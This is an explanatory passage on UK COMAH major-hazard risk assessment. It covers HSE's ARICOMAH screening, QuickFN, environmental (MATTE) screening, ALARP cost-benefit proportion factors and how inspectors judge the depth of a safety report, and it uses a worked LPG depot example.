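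*'Worst case' methodology for the initial assessment of societal risk* (Carter and Hirst, 2000) describes an early version of the worst-case method for land-use planning. When a company proposes a new major hazard site, HSE advises the local planning authority on whether the location is suitable. Carter and Hirst used a single worst-case accident to bring societal risk into that advice early and to decide how much more analysis HSE needed to do.

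HSE later adapted the idea for safety reports. Hirst and Carter published the new version in 2002 as ARICOMAH, the COMAH Approximate Risk Integral. It needs only two inputs, the largest number of people an accident could kill (Nmax) and the frequency of that accident (f). HSE designed it to help inspectors judge whether an operator's assessment was deep enough. HSE accepted that full QRA was the best way to study societal risk but recognised that operators with limited time and money were reluctant to do it.

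### The calculation for the depot

ARICOMAH fills in everything below the worst case by assuming that the site's F-N curve has a slope of −1, like HSE's criterion line. HSE considers that past accidents support this. In symbols, the frequency of accidents killing N or more people is

F(N) = f × Nmax / N

The depot's fireball has a frequency of 40 per million years and would kill 30 people. The assumption therefore implies 80 accidents per million years that kill 15 or more people, and 1,200 that kill at least one.

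Adding up F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on up to F(Nmax) gives the potential loss of life (PLL). This works because an accident that kills three people appears in F(1), F(2) and F(3), so the sum counts it three times, once for each death. The result is

PLL = f × Nmax × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/Nmax)

For an Nmax of 30, the term in brackets is about 4.0, so the depot's PLL is 40 × 30 × 4.0, or about 4,800 deaths per million years.

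This is four times the 0.0012 deaths a year (1,200 per million years) from the depot's short QRA, which counted only the fireball. The screening calculation assumes that the depot can also have smaller, more frequent accidents, such as a hose fire that kills a tanker driver, although no one has studied them.

HSE set two boundaries for the result, in a circular it has since withdrawn. A site below 520 is broadly acceptable, and one above 75,000 is "uncomfortably high". The depot is in between. The same tanks would score very differently in other places, if everyone still lived 300 metres away and had the same one in five chance of dying:

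| Residents | Nmax | PLL (deaths per million years) | HSE's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 220 | Broadly acceptable |
| 150 | 30 | 4,800 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 1,500 | 300 | 75,400 | Uncomfortably high |

The risk to any one resident is 8 in a million a year in all three rows, so anyone who looked only at individual risk would ask for the same depth of assessment in each place. Looking only at societal risk would also be a mistake. In the top row, societal risk is low enough for HSE to be satisfied with good practice, but only if nobody faces a relatively high individual risk that is not ALARP, so the operator would still have to consider the risk to each of the 15 residents.

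HSE describes the change from a qualitative assessment to a full QRA as gradual, so a score of 4,800 does not determine the method by itself. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, the depot's PLL and the resident's individual risk are both a little under halfway up the middle band. These positions suggest a semi-quantitative assessment with some calculation for the fireball. The depot beside 1,500 people would need a QRA.

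### Where the boundaries come from

HSE derived the upper boundary from its limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, which is once in 5,000 years, or 200 per million years. The line through this point with a slope of −1 is F(N) = 10,000/N.

HSE's circular gives neither the units of its boundaries nor the sums behind them, but the figures are easy to reproduce. Adding up 10,000/N for N from 1 to 1,000 gives about 74,900, which rounds to 75,000 deaths per million years. HSE assumed that the lower boundary was a hundredth of the upper one, which makes the line 100/N. Adding that up for N from 1 to 100 gives about 519. The sums seem to stop at different death tolls, which would explain why the upper boundary is 144 times the lower one rather than 100.

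If this reconstruction is right, the upper boundary is too lenient for many sites, because it is based on a site where an accident could kill up to 1,000 people. A site with a smaller worst case has fewer terms to add up, so its score is lower. Suppose a site's worst accident kills 50 people and happens once in 5,000 years, which is HSE's limit. Its PLL is 200 × 50 × 4.5, or 45,000, which is well inside the middle band. The accident would have to happen about once in 3,000 years for the score to reach the boundary of 75,000. An inspector would therefore need to check the original criterion as well as the score.

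### Giving extra weight to large accidents

PLL gives 100 deaths in one accident the same weight as 100 accidents with one death each. ARICOMAH originally used the risk integral, which gave large accidents extra weight. The risk integral's boundaries were 2,000 and about 500,000.

HSE's circular does not give the formula for the risk integral either, but both boundaries fit an index that raises each accident's death toll to the power 1.4 before multiplying by its frequency. One accident with 100 deaths therefore counts as much as 631 accidents with one death each. The index is about 1,860 and 520,000 for the two lines above. The depot would score about 12,000, again in the middle band.

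HSE came to prefer PLL because research had questioned building an aversion to large accidents into the calculation. Its tools still calculated both figures, but it told inspectors to base their judgements on PLL. The change makes little difference at the depot, but it matters more where the worst case is a toxic cloud over a town, because dropping the exponent gives the worst accident much less weight.

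### How rough the screening is

HSE warns inspectors that the inputs may be very uncertain and that the score only indicates the level of risk. The depot would stay in the middle band even if the fireball were nine times rarer or fifteen times more frequent, or if it killed 15 people or 60. For the depot beside 1,500 people, the score of 75,400 is too close to the boundary to tell which band the site belongs in.

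Understating the death toll is a particular danger because it makes a shallower assessment look sufficient. HSE lets operators report deaths in bands, such as 20 to 100 or 100 to 500, instead of exact numbers. It has noticed that operators tend to choose the lower band when an estimate spans two, for example by reporting 50 to 150 deaths as 20 to 100. Using 100 deaths instead of 150 in the screening calculation, at the same frequency, reduces the PLL by more than a third.

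Fowler, Reston and colleagues (2004) reported in *QuickFN* that experience had also shown a bias in ARICOMAH itself. It consistently overestimated how often the worst accident would happen when that accident was a large release travelling in one direction, and the error grew with Nmax. They thought this unimportant for a tool that only screens and ranks sites, but wanted something more accurate for comparing possible improvements.

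QuickFN is an intermediate method between ARICOMAH and a full F-N curve. According to HSE's *Development of an intermediate societal risk methodology*, the consultancy Environmental Resources Management did the research in 2003. The analyst models only the accidents that make up the right-hand end of the curve, from a tenth of Nmax up to Nmax. For values of N below a tenth of Nmax, the analyst draws a straight line with a slope of −1.

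To find out how many accidents they could leave out, Fowler and colleagues calculated full curves for two imaginary but typical plants, one storing chlorine and the other hydrogen fluoride. They then removed accidents from the calculation and checked whether the right-hand end of the curve changed:

| Plant | Accidents in the full calculation | Accidents needed for QuickFN |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 51 | 5 |
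| Hydrogen fluoride | 69 | 12 |

For chlorine, the five releases were the bursting of a full storage vessel, the bursting of a half-full one, and leaks through three sizes of hole below the liquid level. The analyst could ignore every leak from pipework and tanker unloading, because none of them affected the right-hand end of the curve. A coarse map of the surrounding population was also good enough for large accidents.

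The straight line was less accurate at its left-hand end, where it was somewhat below the full curve at both plants and so underestimated the smaller accidents. Fowler and colleagues considered the approximation reasonable, but small accidents matter a great deal to PLL. On a line with a slope of −1 that runs up to 1,000 deaths, F(1) to F(10) contribute nearly 40% of the total. ARICOMAH uses the same slope, so although it tends to exaggerate the largest toxic releases, it may miss some of the risk from small ones.

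QuickFN would save little work at the LPG depot. When Fowler and colleagues tried it on flammable substances, they could not leave out many accidents without distorting the curve. They thought this was probably because fires and explosions don't reach as far as toxic clouds. With a much smaller Nmax, more of the site's accidents are within a factor of ten of the worst one.

### When a rough estimate is not enough

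The screening score also depends on whether the report identifies the worst accident. One example HSE gives of a failing report leaves out the complete failure of a vessel and the loss of all its contents. Such a report would underestimate Nmax, and every later step would then understate how much analysis the site needs. After the Buncefield explosion did serious damage outside the site, HSE had to arrange separate advice on petrol for inspectors.

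A single site's score can also mislead where several sites are close together. HSE holds that the combined risk to a neighbour from all companies must be ALARP and below 1 in 10,000 a year. In the Canvey Island studies, HSE added up the risks from several companies' installations. The second study, about two years after the first, found risks roughly twenty times lower. The drop came partly from proposed safety improvements and partly from better assessment methods, so a first estimate can change a lot before anyone alters the plant.

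HSE's five factors do not include how hard a plant is to understand. *Key Elements of Risk Decisions in the Control of Major Accidents Hazards* (Rushton, 2003) partly addresses this. Rushton, who worked at HSE, wrote that upper-tier operators can seldom rely on industry standards alone to decide whether the risk is tolerable and whether they have done enough. Multiple hazards, complex or novel plant, and risks to groups of people all call for site-specific analysis.

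Rushton thought that such sites can usually place frequencies and consequences in numerical bands instead of giving exact figures, because the methods of estimating them are not accurate. If the consequences are high or the band is very uncertain, the operator can either analyse further or move the accident to a more pessimistic band.

Assuming the more pessimistic likelihood band costs less than further analysis, but it is not always suitable. On the matrix in the previous section, the depot's fireball was rated "improbable", which put its risk in the upper middle band. Moving it up to "remote" would make the risk unacceptable, and the operator would have to stop or spend heavily because of a guess, so it would do better to pay for the analysis. For an accident that could cause only minor injuries, the same move would leave the risk broadly acceptable, and further analysis would waste money.

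An operator can also revisit the depth of its assessment as it learns more. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, by Neilson and Nicholls, presents such a process from a planned guideline. The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), in which companies and regulators work together, was preparing the guideline for publication in the first half of 2026, after trade associations asked HSE to clarify its expectations.

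In this process the operator begins with a table of the site's equipment and contents, with a preliminary estimate of how severe an accident could be. The operator can drop an accident at this stage if it records a simple reason, although it may first need to check the accident's extent and severity. It then analyses the remaining accidents, adds up the risk, and checks each accident's share of the total to see whether it has analysed that accident in enough detail. It can estimate failure frequencies for a whole process unit, a piece of equipment, a sub-assembly or a single component.

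At the depot, fires that burst a vessel account for about 29 of the 40 fireballs per million years, and the split hose for 3. The operator would learn more by studying what else could start a fire near the vessels than by refining the hose calculation.

### Screening for harm to the environment

A count of deaths does not measure environmental damage, so operators need a separate method to assess it. British regulators and companies call an accident that does serious environmental harm a "major accident to the environment", or MATTE. Government guidance from 1999 sets thresholds according to the extent, severity and duration of the damage. For duration, operators must use the time nature would take to recover without help, so they cannot shorten it by promising to clean up.

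CDOIF turned this guidance into a screening method. The operator looks for complete links between a source of pollution, a pathway and a receptor. A diesel tank could be the source, a surface drain the pathway and a trout river the receptor. If any of the three is missing, that combination cannot cause an accident. The LPG depot would have few links to examine, because most spilled LPG would evaporate before reaching a river.

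At the diesel site, the operator first assumes that all its controls fail, so the bund leaks, the drain valve is open and nobody notices in time. If enough diesel could then reach the river to cross a threshold, the site has the potential for a MATTE and the operator has to assess the risk. It can take credit for the bund and the valve only at the next stage, when it estimates how often the diesel would get past them.

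The COMAH Competent Authority says it is a common mistake to rule out a major accident to the environment (MATTE) because of safeguards such as bunds. A bund makes the accident less likely but not impossible. But if the site's drains run to a different valley from the river, there is no pathway and the operator can leave the river out of the assessment.

Once the operator has found a possible MATTE, adding up the whole site's risk to each receptor can take a lot of work. *Environmental Risk Assessment*, by Waite, Johns and colleagues, sets out to streamline the CDOIF method. One of them was head of safety at the LPG supplier Calor Gas.

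If the operator shows that no MATTE is possible, COMAH's duty to take all measures necessary does not apply to environmental harm from the site. Regulators concerned about smaller spills must use other laws, such as those on environmental permits.

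## How much argument is needed that nothing more is reasonably practicable

Once an operator has estimated the risk from its site, it still has to show that it could not reasonably reduce that risk further. HSE wants both the estimate and this argument to be deeper where the risk is higher, but it tells inspectors to judge them separately.

A site's risk estimate and its argument that nothing more is reasonably practicable can need very different amounts of detail. The risk to a resident near the LPG depot, 8 in a million a year, is well inside the middle band, so refining the figure would achieve little. But the operator would still have to consider everything it could do to prevent a fireball, and explain why it had not adopted some of those measures. Another operator could pay for a full QRA without considering any improvements.

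Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, describe safety reports full of data sheets, diagrams and equipment specifications but with no argument connecting them. They compare an operator who submits such a report to a bridge builder who throws bricks over his shoulder towards a river and is upset when the inspector can't see a bridge.

### HSE's two questions

HSE reduces the argument to two questions, which the operator answers for each major accident: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

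To answer "What more can I do?", the operator lists possible measures, which takes engineering knowledge, not calculation. At the depot, the list might include automatic water sprays, a heat-resistant coating, a second shut-off valve and a smaller stock of LPG. HSE thinks there will nearly always be something more an operator could do short of closing the plant.

The operator can answer "Why have I not done it?" in words or numbers, depending on how high the risk is without the measure. If a measure looks reasonable on engineering grounds, the operator must adopt it unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The COMAH Competent Authority suggests presenting the answers in a table, with columns for the accident, the option, its benefit and cost, whether the cost is grossly disproportionate, and when the operator will carry it out.

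Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an operator on trial for failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In Edwards v National Coal Board, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh risk against cost before the accident. Rushton and Finch argue that, read strictly, this means a company can defend itself only with an argument it prepared before the accident. They mention a safety report that went only to the company's health and safety manager and the control room, which made it hard to see how the directors could have approved the reasoning.

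### How the answers change with the risk

When the risk is broadly acceptable, the operator can usually rely on good practice if it shows that the standards are up to date and relevant to its plant. The shortest argument Rushton and Finch describe is a statement that good practice covers the whole activity and that the operator follows it.

In the middle band, the operator also needs a site-specific argument that answers both questions. The closer the risk is to the top of the band, the harder HSE expects the operator to search for measures and the more thoroughly the operator must justify rejecting them.

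An operator cannot use cost to justify leaving a risk in the intolerable band, and must reduce it almost regardless of expense. Once it has planned enough improvements to bring the risk into the middle band, it still has to consider whether to reduce it further.

Good practice can be expensive, especially at an old site. The COMAH Competent Authority does not let the operator of a new site use cost-benefit analysis to avoid relevant good practice. The operator of an existing site must compare the plant with current standards, then either commit to upgrading it within a reasonable time or justify keeping it as it is. For example, an old depot may not have room to space its vessels as far apart as a modern code requires. The operator would then have to look for other ways to get the same protection, such as better fireproofing.

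### The proportion factor

To judge whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, analysts often calculate a proportion factor:

proportion factor = cost per death prevented / value of preventing a death

HSE put the value of preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. The value applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people, not to the life of anyone in particular. HSE took its earlier figure, about £1 million in 2001, from the one the government used to appraise new roads.

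At a factor of 1, a measure costs as much as its benefit is worth. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* points out that conventional cost-benefit analysis would reject any measure with a higher factor. The test of gross disproportion, however, can require an operator to spend much more than the benefit is worth. The test deliberately favours safety, although an economist could object that the extra money might save more lives elsewhere. The higher the risk, the less weight the operator may give to cost.

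The courts have not said what ratio of cost to benefit counts as gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula for it. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors that has since been withdrawn, gives a rough range. Near the bottom of the middle band of risk, the ratio must be at least 1, and possibly at least 2, before an operator can reject a measure. At the top of the band, it must be at least 10. In between, inspectors use their professional judgement.

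The range goes back at least to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Others have chosen simpler rules. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, recommends a disproportion factor limit of 10 unless a company already has its own. According to the guide, Ireland's energy regulator does not let operators reject a measure with a factor below 2, and requires a robust justification for rejecting one with a factor from 2 up to 10.

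### The sum for the depot

Suppose the LPG depot's operator is considering automatic controls for its water sprays, which staff now turn on by hand. The controls would prevent about two-thirds of the vessel bursts caused by fire, and so halve the total frequency of fireballs. They would cost £60,000 and last 25 years.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | half of 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
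| Deaths prevented over 25 years | 0.0006 × 25 | 0.015 |
| Value of the benefit | 0.015 × £1.65 million | £24,750 |
| Cost per death prevented | £60,000 / 0.015 | £4 million |
| **Proportion factor** | £4 million / £1.65 million | **2.4** |

If the depot's risk were near the top of the middle band, the operator would have to install the controls, because 2.4 is far below 10. If the risk were near the bottom, the operator could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate, but only by a small margin.

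The 2008 value is out of date. UKOPA raised HSE's 2001 figure in line with retail prices and arrived at about £2.5 million for 2025, which it treats as a minimum. If £60,000 is today's price for the controls, the benefit is worth £37,500 and the factor falls to 1.6. The most the operator would have to spend is the value of the benefit multiplied by the limit on the proportion factor:

| Limit on the proportion factor | Most the operator must spend (2008 value) | Most the operator must spend (UKOPA's 2025 value) |
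|---|---|---|
| 1 | £24,750 | £37,500 |
| 2 | £49,500 | £75,000 |
| 10 | £247,500 | £375,000 |

With a limit of 2, updating the value reverses the decision: £60,000 is too much at the 2008 value but not at UKOPA's.

The depot's actual risk falls inside the band, and HSE has not said how the limit rises between the two ends. If the limit rose from 1 to 10 in direct proportion to individual risk, it would be about 1.6 at the depot's 8 in a million. If it rose by the same amount for every tenfold increase in risk, it would be about 5. At the 2008 value, the operator could reject the controls under the first assumption but not the second. However, HSE gives extra weight to accidents such as a major explosion in a built-up area, so an operator whose vessels could kill 30 neighbours would find it hard to defend leaving out a £60,000 improvement.

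### What to include in the sum

The calculation above leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is discounting, which HSE recommends and which gives less weight to costs and benefits the further they are in the future. At HSE's effective rate of 1.5% a year for safety benefits, the benefit of the controls over 25 years falls from £24,750 to about £20,500, and the factor rises from 2.4 to 2.9.

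The operator must also subtract its own savings from the cost. Suppose a fireball would do £20 million of damage to the depot. Halving the frequency would prevent an average of £10,000 of damage over 25 years, reducing the net cost to £50,000 and the factor to about 2.0. Rushton and Finch note that fires and explosions usually threaten a company's assets more than toxic releases do. They add that improvements the regulator presses for on humanitarian grounds often turn out to have been good business.

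A measure can also move risk from one group to another. In HSE's example, a site replaces a bulk store with drums. Neighbours are safer because less can escape at once, but the workers who change the drums face more risk, so the operator has to deduct that increase from the benefit.

Operators often have to choose among several measures. UKOPA gives worked examples for two invented pipelines, valuing each death prevented at £2.5 million. "Slabbing" means laying protective slabs over the pipe.

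| Pipeline | Measure | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented per year | Proportion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | Extra patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | 4.1 |
| Suburban | 100 metres of slabbing | £3,125 | 0.000364 | 3.4 |
| Rural | 300 metres of slabbing | £9,375 | 0.000370 | 10.1 |
| Rural | 300 metres of thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | 24.9 |

With a limit of 10, the suburban operator has not done enough, and the rural operator can reject the thicker pipe. UKOPA calls slabbing the rural pipeline borderline and tells the operator to check that its assumptions are adequate and cautious before rejecting the slabbing.

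The suburban operator would have to do both the slabbing and the patrols, because HSE tells inspectors to compare every option, and every combination of options, with the same starting point. Measured from the original risk, the two together have a factor of about 5.7. If the operator considered them one at a time, it could stop after the slabbing. Patrols that removed the same share of the remaining risk would prevent far fewer deaths, and their factor would be about 23.

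### Why the sum cannot settle the matter

HSE warns that an estimate of an accident's frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. At the depot, an error of that size would change everything:

| Fireballs per million years | Resident's risk per million years | Position in HSE's bands | Proportion factor (2008 value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | Broadly acceptable | 24 |
| 40 (the estimate) | 8 | Middle | 2.4 |
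| 400 | 80 | Near the top of the middle | 0.24 |

A higher frequency makes the controls better value and also raises the amount the operator must be willing to spend. An operator that underestimates the frequency therefore undervalues the improvement and holds itself to a weaker test.

HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for leaving out a measure, and that an operator can't use one to undermine good practice. An accident can be so rare that the analysis justifies almost no spending, however bad the accident would be. The COMAH Competent Authority gives an illustrative calculation for three tanks whose contents could reach a river through a drain. Replacing the drain with a pumped sump would make serious pollution ten times less likely. If the pollution would cost £10 million and the maximum proportion factor is 2, the operator would have to spend at most £1,350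 over 25 years. The Authority notes that this figure would probably rise if the operator also counted harm to people and property.

The analyst can test the sum with "switching" analysis, which finds the value at which the decision would reverse. The planned CDOIF guideline on risk assessment includes this step, according to Neilson and Nicholls. With a limit of 10 and the 2008 value, the depot's operator would have to install the controls unless fireballs were less than a quarter as frequent as estimated. With a limit of 2, the decision would reverse if fireballs were only about 20% more frequent than estimated, which nobody could rule out. The guideline also counts serious injuries, which the depot's sum leaves out. A draft was open for comment until 27 February 2026, according to the industry network CATCH (2025). Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*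 reported that publication was expected later that year.

Whether more is reasonably practicable should not be decided mechanically, even from a careful calculation. Rushton and Finch argue that a decision process is flawed if a small change in interest rates can reverse the outcome. In most cases, HSE expects inspectors to decide fairly quickly, using professional judgement and perhaps a rough calculation.

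### When HSE turns to precaution

Sometimes the figures are too uncertain for even a crude cost-benefit calculation to help. In its withdrawn note, HSE told inspectors to apply the precautionary principle when two conditions hold. First, there must be good reason to believe that serious harm could occur, based on evidence or a plausible account of how it would happen, even if the likelihood is remote. Second, the risk assessment must be so uncertain that nobody can confidently use costs and benefits to rule out a measure. The operator should then adopt measures that seem reasonable at first sight, without waiting for better figures.

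The depot arguably meets both conditions. LPG vessels have exploded elsewhere, and a tenfold error in the frequency would change the proportion factor from 2.4 to 24 or 0.24. The operator should therefore install the automatic controls, which are ordinary engineering and modestly priced. The operator would have a much stronger case for refusing to move the whole depot.

However, many major hazards could meet these conditions, because the frequencies of rare accidents are usually uncertain. HSE's note gives no cost above which a measure stops looking reasonable. Precaution therefore removes the need for a reliable frequency but still leaves inspectors to judge the cost, much as they do when deciding whether a disproportion is gross.

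### Risks that are purely societal

The argument changes again when a site could kill many people but exposes each of them to very little risk. Suppose 1,500 people live near the depot instead of 150, and fireballs are a tenth as frequent as estimated. Each resident's risk is then 0.8 in a million a year, which is broadly acceptable. But a fireball could kill 300 people, and the site would score about 7,500 on HSE's screening calculation, well inside the middle band for societal risk.

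In its note on ALARP decisions, HSE tells inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately, and says that the operator must adopt a measure if either makes it reasonably practicable. But HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in a purely societal risk, so it only asked operators to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. It hoped for larger improvements when companies replaced worn-out plant with something safer. Under that policy, inspectors could have encouraged the operator to install the £60,000 controls but would not have forced it to, even though 300 lives were at stake.

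## How inspectors judge whether a COMAH risk assessment is deep enough

Inspectors judge an upper-tier site's safety report against the *Safety Report Assessment Manual*, which the COMAH Competent Authority wrote for its own staff but also publishes. A risk assessment specialist checks the "predictive" part of the report, which covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Other specialists check subjects such as mechanical engineering, human factors and emergency response.

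Inspectors had no such criteria under the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH), which COMAH replaced. Welsh, who worked at HSE, writes in *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports* that they used internal guidelines to look for serious gaps. HSE had consultants draft the predictive criteria and tested them in 1998 on reports from four volunteer companies. Nobody raised serious concerns about the criteria, but people asked how much detail the authority expected.

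### The six criteria

HSE's guides for assessing reports under the 1999 regulations have six main predictive criteria:

| Criterion | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | How it uses risk assessment to decide on safety measures |
| 3.2 | That its information and data are good enough for the analysis |
| 3.3 | That it has identified all potential major accidents and chosen a representative set to analyse |
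| 3.4 | How likely the accidents are, or the conditions in which they could happen |
| 3.5 | How far the harm would reach and how bad it would be |
| 3.6 | That it has taken all necessary measures |

The current manual dates from 2015. HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* states that HSE updated the procedures but not the content that assessors look for, and it still lists the older guides. The criterion numbers in the table may not match the current manual, because HSE has renumbered criteria before. HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* states that the technical criteria changed from a "5" series to a "12" series in 2006.

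### Deciding what to expect

Suppose the LPG depot submits its safety report. The assessor first takes a quick look at the site, its surroundings, its safeguards and the largest number of people an accident could hurt. The depot has four 60-tonne vessels and 150 residents nearby, and its worst-case accident would kill 30 people. The assessor uses these facts to decide how deep the analysis should be before checking the report against the criteria in detail.

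HSE wants this decision made early because that exposes the worst mismatches. If the site needs some figures for likelihood and the operator has argued only in words, the report may be "grossly insufficient". For a revised report, the assessor concentrates on what has changed.

The assessor's overview relies heavily on the operator's description of the site, which might be wrong. HSE suggests that assessors who are unsure about an issue talk to colleagues who know the site or the planning situation around it.

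### Testing the analysis

HSE tells assessors not to treat the criteria as a tick list. Under criterion 3.1, for example, they ask whether the operator uses risk assessment routinely or has done a few calculations just for the safety report. HSE advises them to look for the answer in the operator's accident prevention policy, since a consultant may have written the accident analysis. The depot's operator could therefore buy an excellent QRA and still do badly on this criterion if its managers never used the results.

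Assessors also check that the analysis allows for human error. HSE finds that operators often consider only a failure to act and forget that someone might do the wrong thing, break a rule or make a mistake during maintenance. Some operators rely on heroics, such as a worker returning to the control room while affected by toxic gas.

If the operator puts a number on human reliability in a fault tree, the assessor should check that the result is not sensitive to that number. The same concern applies to the depot's LOPA, because staff turn on the water sprays by hand. If the chance of the sprays failing were 0.3 instead of the assumed 0.1, a fireball from a split hose would be three times as likely. HSE would want the operator to justify the figure from the alarms and controls its staff use, not copy it from a table.

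Criterion 3.1 also covers accidents the operator has left out. The operator can ignore a meteor strike, and it can ignore all leaks through holes smaller than, say, 10 millimetres if it shows that they would not hurt anyone. However, a small leak into a confined space might explode and cause a worse accident.

However, if a very severe accident requires a component to fail, a person to respond wrongly and a safeguard to be unavailable, the operator can't dismiss it just by stating that its probability is "judged to be less than 10⁻⁶". The depot's hose fire is such an accident, so the operator has to explain its estimate.

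### What every report needs

Where a qualitative assessment is enough, HSE still wants the assessor to apply all six main criteria, but the assessor need not apply the probability criteria rigorously or examine the detailed sub-criteria closely. The operator can support its case with good practice, guidance from regulators or trade associations, or historical data, as long as it argues the case well.

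Even a simple site may have to explain why following a code is enough. If the operator relies on an unpublished company standard, it has to show that the standard is fit for purpose. If a published code was written to protect workers, an operator with close neighbours may have to show that the code protects them too.

Every report must cover the risk to people in occupied buildings, and the extent and severity of major accidents, including rare ones that would hurt many people. HSE originally asked for the number of deaths, serious injuries and hospital admissions in each accident scenario. Because operators were reluctant to publish such figures, HSE issued a circular allowing them to give broad bands instead, or maps with a description of the people within range. HSE's solicitors confirmed that it could legally enforce this requirement.

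For the depot's fireball, the operator could draw rings around the vessels on a map and describe who lives inside them. For a chlorine works, HSE would also want a discussion of how wide the gas cloud would be, which way the wind blows and where people are.

The local authority needs the same information to write its emergency plan for the area around the site. Firefighters and hospitals have to prepare for 30 casualties whether the operator describes the fireball as "unlikely" or calculates its frequency.

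### From one assessor to the authority's conclusions

The assessor records each deficiency on a form, with the page and paragraph of the report and what the operator needs to supply. For example, a report that left out the complete failure of a vessel would fail criterion 3.3. The form goes to an assessment manager, who coordinates the specialists. At a final meeting the team decides how to classify each issue for the inspection plan. The risk specialist contributes to the team's view on whether the risks are ALARP, but does not decide this alone.

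The COMAH Competent Authority tries to prevent some problems before the report arrives. According to its *Understanding COMAH*, the local inspector aims to meet the operator at least six months before a five-yearly revision is due and goes through any corrections outstanding from last time. Once the report arrives, the authority sends its conclusions within four months, or six for more significant changes. The first follow-up inspection takes place within six to nine months of the review.

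At that inspection, the authority checks whether the site matches the report. It prefers to spend its time on site and keep office-based assessment short. An inspector there can discover that nobody has tested the depot's sprays for two years, even if the operator has described them well in the report.

### If the report is not good enough

Under regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the authority must send the operator its conclusions within a reasonable time or, if necessary, prohibit the site from operating. A thin risk assessment may indicate the serious deficiencies that call for prohibition, but the plant itself may still be sound.

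More often, the COMAH Competent Authority asks for more information or follows up the weakness at an inspection. The inspector sends a report within four weeks, listing the actions the law requires, and asks the operator to reply within another four weeks. The inspector may also recommend improvements beyond the legal minimum, which the operator is free to ignore. If the operator ignores the required actions, the authority will "most probably" take enforcement action, which can include a formal notice or prosecution.

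An operator that thinks the authority is asking for too much can raise this with the site inspector, then with the manager responsible for the site's inspections. If that fails, it can use a challenge procedure that the authority and industry developed together. *Appeal a regulatory decision from the Environment Agency* describes the agency's own process for England.

The *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013), by the government's business department, BIS, found that companies were generally reluctant to challenge their regulator. They feared damaging the relationship and doubted that a manager would overrule an inspector. The authority also charges by the hour, so a longer argument could mean a larger bill. Some companies didn't know they could challenge a decision.

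### Two regulators at one site

HSE normally leads on harm to people and the Environment Agency on harm to the environment, according to the Environment Agency's *Control of major accident hazards COMAH offences*. HSE's risk specialist considers only harm to people. The two regulators can therefore reasonably expect different depths of assessment in the same safety report.

For example, if the diesel site beside the trout river stood in open country, HSE could accept a short qualitative assessment of the danger to people, while the Environment Agency could ask for a detailed study of how diesel could reach the river. At the LPG depot, which poses little threat to rivers, HSE would ask for a detailed study of the danger to people, and the Environment Agency could accept a short qualitative assessment.

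Inspectors' judgements about depth are harder to defend when the regulators disagree about method. One company told BIS that the regulators applied principles such as ALARP differently and asked for the same information in different ways. Other companies praised the regulators' joint planning.

### What the early reports lacked

The first CIMAH reports often left out the worst accidents. Welsh writes that companies dismissed them as "non credible" without justification, or assumed that shut-off systems and staff would always respond correctly. Many companies had done much more analysis, sometimes including a QRA, than they put in their reports.

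COMAH required operators to show that they had done enough, and many found this difficult. *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* (Britton, 2003) reported that HSE and its partners initially returned up to 30% of reports for more work. There were just over 350 upper-tier sites at the time, so that could be about 100 reports. The operators had failed to show that their sites were safe and that nothing more could be done, but Britton, who worked at HSE, stressed that the sites were not necessarily unsafe.

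Operators commonly described their safety measures without connecting them to particular accidents. They also cited company standards without explaining what those standards covered, and claimed to have taken all necessary measures without showing how they had chosen them. Britton recommended linking each hazard to its consequences and safeguards in a table, which costs far less than a QRA.

Rushton found that many operators whose reports were questioned thought the authority wanted far more numbers, when the usual problem was a missing step in the reasoning. For example, an operator might state the reliability of an automatic shutdown system without explaining why the site needed that level of reliability. Rushton's charitable explanation for such gaps was that some employees knew how to make the decision, even if the company itself did not, and the less charitable one was that nobody had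 made it.

An assessor judging the depth of a poorly argued report may ask for "more", and the operator may respond with a more elaborate calculation that leaves the same gap in the argument.

### Complaints about consistency

HSE tells assessors that consistency "does not mean uniformity". They should treat similar circumstances similarly, and can draw on model reports and colleagues' experience.

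Companies accepted some variation, but inconsistency was still one of the most frequent complaints to BIS. The regulators replied that sites which look alike can differ in less obvious ways, such as the geology underneath them. That may explain why two sites get different treatment, but not why opinions about the same site changed when a new inspector arrived, as companies also reported. One company described inspectors reaching "completely different conclusions after looking at exactly the same thing".

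The evidence is limited because BIS carried out a short review, relied on companies and trade bodies that chose to contribute, and deliberately focused on problems. It did not measure how often inspectors disagreed. Most contributors thought highly of the inspectors, and one said consistency had improved.

Companies also told BIS that they were sometimes asked to prove a negative, and that there was no clear understanding of when they had done enough. HSE's guide could leave an operator unsure, because it advises assessors that some cost-benefit analysis is usually needed to decide which improvements are reasonably practicable, but later tells them not to expect detailed cost-benefit calculations in a safety report. An operator can satisfy both by doing a rough calculation, but the assessor decides how rough it can be.

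### The withdrawn circulars

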